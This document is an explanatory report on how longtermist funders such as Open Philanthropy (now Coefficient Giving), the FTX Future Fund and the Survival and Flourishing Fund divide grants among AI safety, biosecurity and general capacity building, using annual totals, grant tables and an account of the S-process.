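# How longtermist funders divide their money between AI risk, other named risks and general capacity

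## What counts as broad or targeted spending, and who the funders are

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. A small group of funders pays for most longtermist philanthropic work: AI safety research, defences against engineered pandemics, work on nuclear weapons policy, and recruiting and training people to do all of this. The largest funder, Open Philanthropy, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Each funder has to decide how much of its money goes to AI, how much to other named risks, and how much to people and institutions that could work on any of them.

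The philosopher Nick Beckstead set out the reasoning behind longtermism in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). He argued that humanity may survive for millions or even trillions of years, so the expected value of the future (the value of each possible future, weighted by its probability) is enormous. He also argued that some things people can do now would improve the future's course by more than a ridiculously small amount, and he counted one part in a million as enough. He concluded that improving that course is what matters most from a global perspective, which is a stronger claim than calling it a key priority. He wrote that he did not have great confidence in this conclusion.

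Beckstead also distinguished broad from targeted approaches to the task. Broad approaches, such as better education for talented young people, rely on benefits that nobody can foresee in detail and that spread as the people helped go on to affect others. Targeted approaches aim at a more specific effect, such as stopping an asteroid from hitting the Earth. He described a spectrum between the two, with teaching children to be good stewards of the future somewhere in the middle.

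In a talk that July, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (2013), he drew the distinction slightly differently, between work on specific pivotal challenges and work on humanity's capacity to deal with a broad range of them. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours adopted much the same version in *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (2017). This version is easier to apply to a budget, because you can usually tell from a grant description which problems the money serves, but rarely how foreseeable the benefits are. Targeted spending, then, is money a funder gives to reduce one named risk, such as an AI catastrophe or an engineered pandemic. Broad spending is money a funder gives to make people and institutions better able to handle many problems, including ones nobody has yet thought of.

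### Three categories for a grant list

Many grants fit neither description. A course that trains AI safety researchers adds people and skills, as broad spending does, but nearly all of its benefit comes from reducing one risk. *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, distinguishes two things "broad" can refer to, the number of causal steps between an intervention and its intended effect and the number of causal paths that lead there. The training course has many steps, since a student must finish it, find a job and produce research that somebody uses, but only one path, through AI.

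Three categories sort such grants better than two:

- General capacity is people, organisations and knowledge useful against many risks. Conferences and career advice for anyone who wants to work on catastrophic risk belong here.
- Risk-specific capacity is people, organisations and knowledge built for one risk, such as the course for AI safety researchers.
- Direct work on one risk is the research, policy work or engineering that should itself lower the risk.

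General capacity is what broad spending pays for, and direct work is targeted on anyone's definition. The trouble comes from risk-specific capacity, which one analyst will count as broad and another as targeted. (The scheme has awkward cases of its own. A food stockpile that would help after either a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption is direct work, but on more than one risk.)

Open Philanthropy's staff drew a similar line between direct work and capacity building in *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, a call for proposals. They defined transformative AI as progress that changes civilisation at least as much as the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions did. They invited applications for training programmes, events, groups and media, and gave as past examples BlueDot's online courses and MATS, a research training programme in Berkeley, California.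 They were unlikely to give general support to an academic laboratory's research, though they might pay for a training programme hosted there. They said "the line can be fuzzy" and expected many grants to have both a direct and a capacity-building component.

A funder's own labels do not settle whether a grant is broad or targeted. Open Philanthropy long ran a programme named Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, earlier titled "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* defines a global catastrophic risk as a danger that could do people grave and perhaps permanent harm all over the world, such as a pandemic that wrecks the world economy. The programme aimed to increase the number of people working to prevent such events, with a special focus on biosecurity and advanced AI. Open Philanthropy used this label for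 an October 2024 grant for the running costs of Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to donors whose work covers nuclear weapons as well as AI. It used the same label for a January 2025 grant to ARENA, which teaches machine-learning engineering to people who will go into technical AI safety jobs, according to the copy of the grant note in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. The label therefore covered both general capacity and capacity for AI alone.

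The share of spending counted as broad can depend heavily on how training is classified. Suppose a funder spends $100 million in a year, with $30 million going to general community building, $40 million to training AI safety researchers and $30 million to AI safety research. An analyst who counts training as capacity reports that 70% of the money is broad, while an analyst who counts it under the risk it serves reports 30%. Both calculations are correct, but the first describes a funder that invests mostly in people, and the second describes one that spends mostly on AI safety.

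This choice affects published totals and trends. When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, it split the capacity-building programme between a fund for transformative AI and a fund for cross-cutting work on catastrophic risks. The team and its work stayed the same. Someone comparing labels from before and after the split could report a fall in capacity-building spending and a rise in AI spending that came from the relabelling.

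### Who supplies the money and who picks the grants

Among these funders, the people who supply the money seldom choose the grants. The clearest case is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Tuna. Staff at Coefficient Giving, which Tuna chairs, research causes and recommend grants, and Good Ventures has paid for most of them. Tuna told the interviewer that for years she cared most about global health, and that she came to share her colleagues' urgency about AI as she saw evidence of progress accumulate and because she trusted those closest to the work.

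When it changed its name, Coefficient Giving (2025) turned its programme areas into funds that other donors can support. It directed more than $200 million from such donors in 2025, across all its causes. Outside donors can support a single fund, and Coefficient has accepted that their choices may move the overall division of money away from the one its own staff would think best.

The FTX Future Fund lasted less than a year. Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, funded it in 2022. Beckstead, who had spent years as a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, led the team that chose the grants. The team resigned that November as the exchange collapsed.

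Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began in 2019. He leaves much of the choice of projects to outside evaluators through the S-process, which *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* describes. Each evaluator ranks the projects, and each funder decides which evaluators to follow and in what proportion. Funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If one is giving $20 million and another $5 million, a $500,000 project costs them $400,000 and $100,000. Lightcone Commons, a platform that Oliver Habryka started in 2026, uses the same procedure, and both Tallinn and Moskovitz have joined its first round.

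That other fund was the Long-Term Future Fund, which pooled donations from the public from 2017 and specialised in small grants to individuals and new projects. Its managers spent a minority of their time on grantmaking and the rest running organisations or doing research, on the idea that people in the field judge it better. Its remit was broadly longtermist, though by their own account it had come to focus mostly on AI risk over its last few years. In 2026 they decided to close it. Its successor has a narrower remit. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* says the new fund will for now support biosecurity and nuclear work only where those fields meet AI.

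Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mainly advises wealthy donors. Its staff find and vet the grants, and the money comes from a donor's own foundation or donor-advised fund, or from one of Longview's funds. Totals for the money Longview has directed can therefore include grants that also appear in somebody else's accounts. In August 2022 Longview also launched a fund for the general public, the *Emerging Challenges Fund*, which it ran until this year and is now closing. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* describes how the closure affects small donors. Since 2023 that organisation, which recommends charities, had relied on the Long-Term Future Fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund to distribute what people gave it for catastrophic risks. It approached eight possible replacements in 2026 and found one ready for evaluation,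 a Longview fund that deals only with nuclear weapons.

Two more funders matter mainly because of their recent or expected growth. Macroscopic Ventures, formerly Polaris Ventures, is a Swiss nonprofit that makes for-profit investments as well as grants. Its AI work concentrates on misuse, cooperation between advanced AI systems and the welfare of AI systems, and it also gives to animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, so its wealth depends on the company's value. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the foundation's "AI resilience" team, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's impact on young people. The foundation fits the label "longtermist" least well of these funders, since its other areas are life sciences, AI's economic impact and support for communities.

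### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Open Philanthropy chose its causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, and Coefficient Giving has kept these tests. Coefficient Giving's current *Strategic Cause Selection* defines importance as how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little attention and money the problem gets from others, on the reasoning that a dollar tends to go further where less is already being spent. Tractability is whether philanthropic money can contribute to significant progress. Open Philanthropy's earlier wording counted reduced odds of global catastrophes towards importance, along with gains in income and health, which is how AI risk and malaria came to be measured on the same scale.

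The organisation's favourite example is lead poisoning. It now estimates that lead causes more than 1.5 million deaths a year (the essay announcing its new name gave a figure of around 1 million), and before 2024 philanthropists spent only $10 million to $15 million a year on the problem. The problem also looked tractable. After a 2019 study found high levels of lead in Bangladeshi turmeric, the authorities acted, and a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%. In 2024 Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, launched a fund for the problem with other donors.

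A funder wants to know the marginal return in each area, meaning the good done by the next dollar spent there, and the three tests are proxies for it. If that dollar would do more in biosecurity than in AI safety, money should move to biosecurity until the two returns are equal. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes Open Philanthropy's practice in these terms and treats the three tests as a substitute in areas where estimating cost-effectiveness directly would be too difficult or too prone to error.

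Nobody can measure how much a grant lowered the probability of a bioterrorist attack in the way one can measure lead in blood. Coefficient's staff say that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants is less informative for catastrophic risks, and that they rely more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking. The division of money between AI and other risks therefore depends much more on judgement than the division between lead and malaria does.

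Over the past decade Coefficient has also come to give significantly more weight to importance and somewhat less to tractability, because its staff found that a problem that looks hopeless in the second year of funding may become tractable by the fifth. This shift favours AI for anyone who already thinks it is the largest risk. Neglectedness counts against AI as its funding grows, since a crowded field has fewer good opportunities left, but Coefficient does not require a cause to be neglected if it is important enough.

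A cause that passes the tests goes through a shallow investigation and then a deeper one, often with some exploratory grants, before Coefficient hires a leader and commits money for several years. After that, the cause's share of the budget cannot change quickly. Coefficient also splits its resources among several moral outlooks, which it calls worldview diversification, so the tests alone do not fix the budget. The tests are hardest to apply to general capacity. A funder can ask how many people lead poisoning harms, but when a programme prepares people for problems nobody has yet identified, there is no specific problem whose size or crowdedness the funder could look up.

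## How Open Philanthropy divided its money, 2014 to 2026

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell Labs, a project inside the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2014 Alexander Berger, then a researcher on the project and now Coefficient Giving's chief executive, published an early ranking of the catastrophic risks its staff might work on. He put biosecurity first, geoengineering second and AI third (Berger 2014, *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*).

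### Biosecurity before AI, 2014 and 2015

Berger judged the risks on importance, tractability and crowdedness, the inverse of neglectedness. He thought catastrophic risks as a group were important and uncrowded but did badly on tractability, because the events are so rare that a funder would struggle to tell whether its money had helped.

He set most natural risks aside with a general argument. Humans have existed for a few hundred thousand years. If they had faced a 10% chance of extinction every 10,000 years, their chance of surviving thirty such periods would have been about 4% (0.9 to the thirtieth power), so the true background risk is probably much lower. He noted that this reasoning is open to doubt, since people can only look back on a history in which they survived. But his estimates for particular risks were also low. He put the remaining chance of a globally catastrophic asteroid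 impact at about 1 in 100,000 over the next century. The general argument does not extend to new technology, because humanity has no comparable track record with it.

Then he looked at what other donors were funding. American philanthropists spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on climate change and tens of millions on nuclear security. He knew of no other catastrophic risk that attracted more than single-digit millions. He dropped nuclear weapons from his list because other donors already spent so much on them, although he thought they could do as much direct harm as the risks he kept.

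Biosecurity came first because natural pandemics were already a danger and engineered pathogens were a growing one. The US government spent about $5 billion on it in 2012 and foundations spent very little, so a philanthropist might influence how the much larger government budget was used. Geoengineering here mostly means reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, and Berger found that research on it received only about $10 million a year worldwide.

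AI came third, and Berger guessed that it would get less money than the other two if the project took it up at all. Most academic AI researchers seemed unworried about powerful autonomous systems arriving quickly, and he was inclined to defer to them. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder and later Open Philanthropy's first chief executive, added a note to the post saying he found AI considerably more promising than Berger did. He thought the stakes justified work on AI even if the chance of making a difference was low.

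Open Philanthropy assigned staff time in line with Berger's ranking. In October 2014, Howie Lempel was investigating biosecurity and geoengineering in depth, while AI was among the topics studied less closely.

By early 2015 two events had changed the staff's view of AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, held a conference of AI experts. An open letter that followed made the cause look more important to the staff by persuading them that many qualified people saw real risks worth preparing for. Elon Musk then committed $10 million to research on the subject, which made the cause look more crowded.

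The revised ranking Open Philanthropy published that year kept biosecurity on top, with a full-time hire as the first goal. AI moved into a group of second priorities, alongside geoengineering, geomagnetic storms (bursts of solar activity that can damage power grids) and work that cuts across several risks. The staff described biosecurity as the most threatening risk on their list "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence", so the difference in rank came mostly from the state of the two fields. Biosecurity was large and complicated and needed a specialist, while AI risk was a small field, and the staff did not know what Musk's money would leave for others to fund.

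Cross-cutting work is the earliest broad spending in the record. It included improving food security, forecasting future risks, building general resilience to shocks and finding better ways to govern new technology. In 2015 it was on par with AI. Staff had looked a little into food security and found no consensus on which projects were promising.

The first grants were small. In 2015 Good Ventures gave $300,000 to a study panel on biodefence, $500,000 to an initiative on governing solar geoengineering and $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute for work on AI risk. AI got more than the other two combined, even though biosecurity was ranked as the top priority, because the ranking was mainly about where to hire. That June, Good Ventures gave $25 million to GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households.

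### AI as a priority, and half the capital for the long term

In May 2016 Karnofsky announced that AI would be a major priority for the year. He committed mainly senior staff time, since he was not sure that large grants would be available immediately. The decision was based on an estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years, which Berger (2025) quotes in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. Dating the shift to AI by grants alone would put it too late, because lists of grants don't include staff time.

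The money that followed went mostly to capacity. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger recalled that talent and strategic clarity were scarce, and that the field was so small that the organisation mainly funded training pipelines and young research centres. His example is MATS, the Berkeley training programme. In 2019, Open Philanthropy made a first grant of $250,000 to its forerunner, then a student side project. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. Under the previous section's three-way scheme, this is risk-specific capacity. Filing the early AI spending under "AI" therefore hides the fact that a good part of it went to training people and building organisations.

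In January 2018 Open Philanthropy published an update on cause prioritisation, the closest it has come to a formula for its whole budget. In it, Karnofsky explained how staff expected to recommend dividing the money. He proposed splitting the capital into buckets, each with its own standard for grants. The standard for a long-termist bucket would be how much a grant improved civilisation's long-term prospects. For others it would be the good done within about fifty years, to people alone or to people and animals. The simplest alternative was to score every grant on one scale, such as lives improved per dollar, and fund whatever scored best. Karnofsky expected that method to put nearly all the money behind a single outlook, depending on how one weighed future generations or animals.

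Karnofsky said staff should set the size of each bucket by starting from how plausible they found each outlook. They would give more to an outlook if much more was at stake should it be right, which favours the long-termist one. They would also consider what bargains the outlooks might strike if each were a separate person with its own money. For example, they might agree that the long-termist bucket would get more than its starting share if the chance of civilisation collapsing in the next century turned out to be above some level, and that the other buckets would get more if it turned out to be low. Karnofsky thought the long-termist bucket already had a similar claim to a larger share, because opportunities to reduce risks from AI and other sources looked better than one would have guessed beforehand.

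The provisional shares were:

- at least 50% of all available capital for long-termist buckets;
- about 10% for "straightforward charity", meaning help for people in need that rests on ordinary evidence, which for the time being meant GiveWell's recommendations;
- at least $50 million a year for policy work and at least $50 million a year for scientific research, for about five years or more;
- a substantial amount, with no figure attached, for farm animal welfare.

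The percentages apply to capital that Good Ventures would give away over decades, and its giving might not peak for ten years or more, so a single year in which catastrophic risks got 40% of grants would still be consistent with the plan. The categories also overlap, since a grant for pandemic research could count towards both the minimum for science and the long-termist half. Karnofsky called all of these allocations likely but not settled, and Good Ventures' funders kept the final decision.

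He also did not divide the long-termist half. He said it could pay for work on AI, biosecurity and other catastrophic risks, and for the broader aims of international peace, better government decision-making, and support for long-termist work in the effective altruism movement. The 2018 update therefore gives a share for the long term as a whole but no separate figure for AI.

Two further features slowed change. Staff would set a fairly stable budget for each focus area and leave most grant choices to its specialists, because the specialists could not compare every grant with those elsewhere. When the right budget for a cause changed, staff would move to it over several years, especially if it was lower.

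Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, published two months later, described the work on allocation as complex and likely to take many years. It also put scientific research at just over $30 million in 2017, so the $50 million floor required a sizeable increase.

### Growth, a pause and a plan to double

Berger (2024) reported in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that Open Philanthropy's spending on catastrophic-risk grants rose more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of staff making them doubled. The average grantmaker was therefore handling more than three times as much money, and Berger considered the slow hiring a mistake.

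Open Philanthropy's staff also hoped to increase the whole budget, recommending about twice as much in 2022 as in 2021 and three times the 2021 level by 2025. According to Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million across all causes in 2022, more than in any earlier year. In its review of 2022, it reported a significant expansion of its longtermist grants. Several open calls for applications had turned up hundreds of promising grants to individuals and small projects.

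Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because Moskovitz still held a lot of Meta stock, and had recovered about half of the loss by March 2024. The FTX Future Fund collapsed in November 2022. Open Philanthropy's staff paused new commitments on catastrophic risks and began an internal review of what budget split to recommend between those risks and global health and wellbeing.

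The review concluded that additional spending should lean towards catastrophic risks despite the losses. Berger explained the reasoning in two steps.

The bar is the minimum cost-effectiveness a grant must reach, and it rises when money is short. Berger's colleagues thought that global health grants clustered close to the bar, while grants on catastrophic risks were spread widely above and below it. Suppose the bar is 10, health grants score between 9 and 12, and catastrophic-risk grants score between 2 and 60. Raising the bar to 13 removes every health grant but only a few of the others, so budget cuts should fall mainly on global health. This depends on the spread of scores being real. Staff judge the value of catastrophic-risk grants much more by opinion than by measurement, so some of the spread may be error.

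Open Philanthropy staff had predicted, "very wrongly, in hindsight", that the Future Fund would eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. Its collapse cut their estimate of future money for catastrophic risks by more than half. Where it lacks good data, Open Philanthropy assumes logarithmic returns, which means that the value of the next dollar in a field is inversely proportional to the field's funding. Under that assumption, the value of the next dollar spent on catastrophic risks more than doubled.

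Berger also counted growing public attention to AI in favour, though he found this harder to weigh. People were discussing AI more, but he still saw little philanthropic money going to it.

In 2023 staff lifted the pause and set a target of roughly doubling catastrophic-risk spending over the following few years. The target covered the whole catastrophic-risk portfolio, including biosecurity and capacity building, with no separate target for AI. Staff had raised the bar for catastrophic-risk grants after the FTX collapse and meant to keep it there, so spending would grow only if enough grants cleared it. They estimated that the supply of such grants had been growing by about 50% a year, with early signs of a slowdown. If it stopped growing, they would have to lower the bar or move money elsewhere, and they had not decided which.

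In the same review, staff cut giving to GiveWell's recommended charities back to $100 million a year, its 2020 level, while maintaining or increasing spending on Open Philanthropy's own health and animal welfare programmes. Berger said the changes together left the split between global health and catastrophic risks within the range Open Philanthropy had communicated over the years.

Little of the increase had happened by the time he wrote. Catastrophic-risk grants had not risen much in 2023, and most of the expansion was in staff.

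The higher bar visibly affected one capacity-building grant. Open Philanthropy had helped pay for Wytham Abbey, a large house near Oxford, as a venue for conferences and workshops for people working on catastrophic risks. The proposal came when FTX was promising large sums and Open Philanthropy's standards had slipped as a result. The grant would not have qualified after FTX collapsed, and Open Philanthropy asked the owner to sell the house. Berger accepted that some grants would look poor once money grew scarce, but he regretted not objecting to this one at the time, mainly because the purchase damaged the reputation of people who had nothing to do with it.

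In 2023 Open Philanthropy renamed its "Longtermism" portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks" because it believed that AI and engineered pandemics threaten people alive today as well as future generations. The same grant may appear under the old name in one document and the new name in another.

### Technical AI safety, from $46 million to $157 million

Open Philanthropy's spending on AI is clearest for technical safety research, which tries to make AI systems reliable and controllable. It spent $46 million on this research in 2024, including about $25 million on better tests of what AI agents can do. Counting commitments, Berger put the 2024 total at "roughly $50 million" in a review the next spring.

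In that review Berger said the organisation had spent too slowly, for two reasons. It had struggled to hire qualified senior people and had failed to find an outside expert to lead the work. Its staff had also been disappointed by the results of earlier grants and had not adjusted fast enough as better AI models made safety experiments more useful. He thought information security, meaning the protection of AI models from theft, had suffered similarly because nobody on staff was clearly responsible for it.

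By the time the review appeared, staff had already opened a call for research proposals, expecting to give out at least $40 million. They had also simplified approval for the call to move faster, and other teams were considering the same change. In 2025 staff made more than 200 technical safety grants totaling $157 million, more than three times the 2024 total. Berger attributed the increase to the work now being limited by money and people rather than by a lack of useful lines of research.

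One grant can change these totals considerably. In November 2025 Coefficient Giving gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). If Coefficient counted the grant as technical safety, it made up nearly a quarter of the year's figure for that category.

### Separate funds

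When Open Philanthropy changed its name in November 2025, it turned each focus area into a fund and split the capacity-building programme between the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund. The latter also took over support for the effective altruism movement's work on catastrophic risks, while support for the movement's work on global health went to a separate fund for effective giving and careers.

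The sources of the money changed as well as the labels. Donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz supplied about 15% of it in 2024 and more than doubled their contribution in 2025. Berger warned in early 2025 that it was becoming wrong to see Open Philanthropy as one funder deciding everything from the top.

Under its new structure, Coefficient also expanded outside AI. The two funds it launched in 2025 deal with economic growth. One covers housing and innovation, mostly in rich countries, and the other covers growth in poorer countries.

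### The published totals, year by year

The annual reviews for 2023 and 2025 give a total for all causes, but the 2024 review does not. None of the three breaks down a year's spending by AI, biosecurity and capacity building, so the table uses technical safety research, the only AI item with a dollar figure.

| Year | All causes | Catastrophic risks as a whole | Technical AI safety | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
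| 2019 | – | starting point for comparison | – | Berger |
| 2022 | over $650M | more than 7 times the 2019 level | – | Coefficient Giving; Berger |
| 2023 | over $750M | little increase on 2022 | – | Berger |
| 2024 | about $650M (inferred) | – | $46M, about 7% | Coefficient Giving; Berger |
| 2025 | over $1B | – | $157M, at most 16% | Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | about $2B expected | – | – | Smith |

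This section uses each total as the organisation stated it and calculates the share for technical safety by dividing those grants by giving to all causes. The 2024 total is an inference. Coefficient gave over $1 billion in 2025 and called that an increase of more than 50%, so the 2024 total was at or below about $670 million if the 2025 total was only just over $1 billion. The figures for outside donors are consistent with this estimate, since their 15% share of $650 million would be a little under $100 million, and their giving more than doubled to just over $200 million. The estimate is below the $750 million a year that Berger reported in March 2024, so either giving fell in 2024 or the two totals count different things.

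Technical safety is only part of what Coefficient spends on AI. A separate team pays for AI governance and policy, and the capacity-building team has paid for courses and mentoring for people entering the field. AI's full share was therefore higher than 7% in 2024 and, unless the 2025 total was well over $1 billion, higher than 16% in 2025. The rise in technical safety spending is large enough to show a real shift towards AI research. It does not show whether AI grew at the expense of biosecurity or capacity building, because all three could have grown in a year when the total rose by half.

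In 2024, Open Philanthropy directed $87 million to GiveWell's recommended charities, about 13% of the inferred total. That was slightly more than the tenth proposed for straightforward charity in 2018, the smallest of the proposed shares. The half proposed for long-termist work is harder to check, because neither the reviews nor the 2026 letter includes a dollar figure for the catastrophic-risk portfolio.

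The public grants database is an incomplete source for filling these gaps because it generally omits grants that staff recommended to donors other than Good Ventures. Berger said the database had become almost a copy of Good Ventures' own list. The omitted grants made up about 15% of the money in 2024 and about a fifth in 2025.

Leaving out that much money can distort the shares as well as the totals. Suppose Coefficient directs $1 billion in a year, $300 million of it to AI, and outside donors supply $200 million of the total, including $20 million of the AI money. AI's true share is 30%, but the database would show $280 million out of $800 million, or 35%. If outside donors favoured AI more than Good Ventures does, the database would understate AI's share. The largest fund that Coefficient had opened to outside donors by early 2025 was for lead poisoning, with $104 million to spend over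 four years. This suggests that the database overstated AI's share in 2024, though some outside donors also support AI work and Coefficient has not published how their money is divided.

### Budgets for 2026

In his March 2026 letter, Berger expected nearly every fund to have a bigger budget that year. He warned, however, that giving to AI might not increase dramatically because grantmakers' time was still scarce, ten years after Karnofsky had made AI a priority by assigning senior staff to it. Grantmakers can use their time to make larger grants to existing organisations, which moves money quickly, or to help start new ones, which moves little at first but may allow much larger grants in 2027 and 2028. Berger wrote that he would choose the longer-term growth if the two conflicted.

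This somewhat changes how Coefficient thinks about dividing its money. It had always tried to equalise marginal returns. Berger kept that principle but wanted staff to focus on it less, because many of the best past grants had come from recruiting a founder or helping to set up an organisation, and before that work there was no grant to compare with others. By the same logic, a cause's share in a given year depends on how much of this work staff did two or three years earlier.

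In the same period, Claire Zabel was building a team to prepare for the possibility that transformative AI arrives soon, work she had already been leading. Coefficient also lost three of its longest-serving researchers on AI strategy, Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, and was considering whether to rebuild a research group to guide its AI grants.

By September 2026 Coefficient's total giving was growing faster than in any recent year. Smith reported that it was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, out of about $7 billion since it began. Berger told him that so far it had "spent more than twice as much as last year". He was probably comparing the same months of each year, since twice the 2025 total would already exceed the $2 billion expected for all of 2026.

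Berger gave no separate figure for AI in that interview. One outside compiler has guessed that Coefficient will spend $1 billion on AI in 2026, which would be half of its expected giving. Technical safety received $157 million in 2025. The guess can be right only if spending on governance and AI-related capacity building was already very large, or if AI giving has risen, which Berger said might not happen. If AI giving stayed flat while the total doubled, AI's share would fall by half.

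Straightforward charity still receives roughly the share that Karnofsky proposed. Coefficient allocated $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, a little under 9% of the expected total. Berger wrote in 2024 that he expected to revisit the larger division, between global health and catastrophic risks, before the end of 2026.

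## How other longtermist funders divided theirs

### The FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022, the FTX Future Fund was a potential rival to Open Philanthropy in size. Its staff planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought they could distribute up to $1 billion (*Announcing the Future Fund*). By mid-June they had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to the fund's first update (FTX Future Fund, 2022).

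The fund gave out its money in three ways. Staff chose 25 projects themselves. They also gave more than 100 outsiders, called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and usually approved the regrantors' choices within 72 hours. Finally, they held an open call and funded 69 of the more than 1,700 applications. The table sorts the money by the fund's own areas of interest, in millions of dollars. "Epistemic institutions" are organisations that help people work out what is true, such as forecasting groups.

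| Area | All grants | Chosen by staff | Chosen by regrantors | Open call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | 34 | 24 | 7 | 3 |
| Biorisk and recovery from catastrophe | 30 | 18 | 1 | 12 |
| Artificial intelligence | 20 | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| Empowering exceptional people | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Epistemic institutions | 8 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Economic growth | 7 | 2 | 5 | under 1 |
| Values and reflective processes | 3 | 2 | 1 | under 1 |
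| Great power relations | 2 | 0 | under 1 | 1 |
| Research that can help us improve | 1 | 1 | under 1 | under 1 |
| Space governance | under 1 | 0 | under 1 | under 1 |
| Other | 16 | 15 | under 1 | 1 |
| Total | 132 | 73 | 31 | 27 |

AI received 15% of the money and biosecurity 23%. The effective altruism movement received 26%, and grants for exceptional people and epistemic institutions bring general capacity to about 39%, more than two and a half times AI's share. Some of the community building will have brought people into AI safety, so the real gap is smaller. The table has no heading for nuclear weapons, but nearly all of "Other" is a single $15 million grant to Longview Philanthropy to distribute among nuclear weapons policy, research on global priorities and other longtermist work.

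A few large decisions account for much of this pattern. About $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism (which runs conferences and supports student groups), a $10 million investment in HelixNano (a company developing a Covid-19 vaccine) and Longview's grant together made up 30% of everything the fund had spent. Without the HelixNano investment, biosecurity and AI would each have received about $20 million.

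The division also depended on who chose the grants. Regrantors put about 35% of their money into AI and 3% into biosecurity. Staff put about 19% of the open-call money into AI and 44% into biosecurity, and AI got 7% of the money for grants they sought out themselves. AI grants were also smaller, averaging about $260,000 against $1 million for biosecurity, and many regrants paid for one person to study or change career. Staff were most enthusiastic about regranting and had set aside more than $100 million for it. If they had expanded it and regrantors had kept the same preferences, AI's share would have risen without anyone deciding to raise it.

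The Future Fund's portfolio is weak evidence of how its staff thought money should be divided. Their main objective for 2022 was to test ways of giving money away, and they hadn't yet thoroughly estimated how cost-effective the grants were.

Commitments kept growing over the summer. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) reported that by 1 September staff had committed over $160 million and regrantors over $50 million. Two months later FTX collapsed. The EA Forum's *Future Fund* entry puts the fund's lifetime grants at around $100 million, less than the fund's own total by June, possibly because some commitments never reached the grantees.

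### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

In an ordinary round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, nobody sets a budget for AI or for any other cause. The division comes out of the S-process, which Tallinn developed with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka. "S" stands for simulation, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations* explains. It works in five steps:

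1. The funders agree on a group of recommenders, typically six, who read the applications.
2. Each recommender draws a curve for each application, showing how much good they think the next dollar would do at every level of funding. The curve usually starts high and falls as the project's most urgent needs are met.
3. The recommenders meet several times, vote on which applications to discuss, and revise their curves until the end of the last meeting.
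4. Each funder draws the same kind of curve for each recommender, showing how much the funder values handing that person another dollar to allocate.
5. Software allots the money a little at a time, always to the best remaining use by these curves. Funders can adjust the result and have the final say.

Suppose a funder with $10 million has two recommenders, Alice and Bob. She values Alice's first $6 million of recommendations above anything Bob would pick, and after that she values the two equally, so they each direct half of the remaining $4 million. Alice directs $8 million in total and Bob $2 million. If Alice recommends only AI projects and Bob splits his money evenly between AI and biosecurity, AI gets $9 million. So 90% of the funder's money goes to AI because of how much she trusts each recommender, even though she never chose how much AI should get.

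The process also helps unusual projects. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2-process recommendations announcement*, the round had six recommenders and three funders, and its results favoured projects that at least one recommender was excited about over projects they all agreed on. Tallinn's money has paid for longevity research and for a campaign to give rivers legal rights, though most of it goes to work on advanced AI.

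A careful estimate of AI's share exists only for 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), by an outside analyst, uses the websites of all 89 organisations recommended that year to assign each to one or two causes. The low estimate for AI is $28.2 million out of $34.2 million and counts only organisations that clearly work mainly on AI. The high estimate is $30.6 million and adds the full grant of every organisation that does some AI work. The midpoint is 86% of the total. Biosecurity got about 7%, other catastrophic risks less than 1%, and everything else, including forecasting, community building and fertility, about 6%.

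The analyst's impression is that in earlier years AI was already the largest area but did not have a majority, and more money went to nuclear risk, resilience to any kind of catastrophe, and research on which causes matter most. The analyst attributes the shift towards AI, which seemed to begin in 2024, to advances in AI. Part of the shift may have come from grantees changing their work. The 2025 count classed organisations by their work over the previous two years, because many past grantees had recently moved into AI. A funder that kept supporting the same organisations would therefore have seen its AI share rise.

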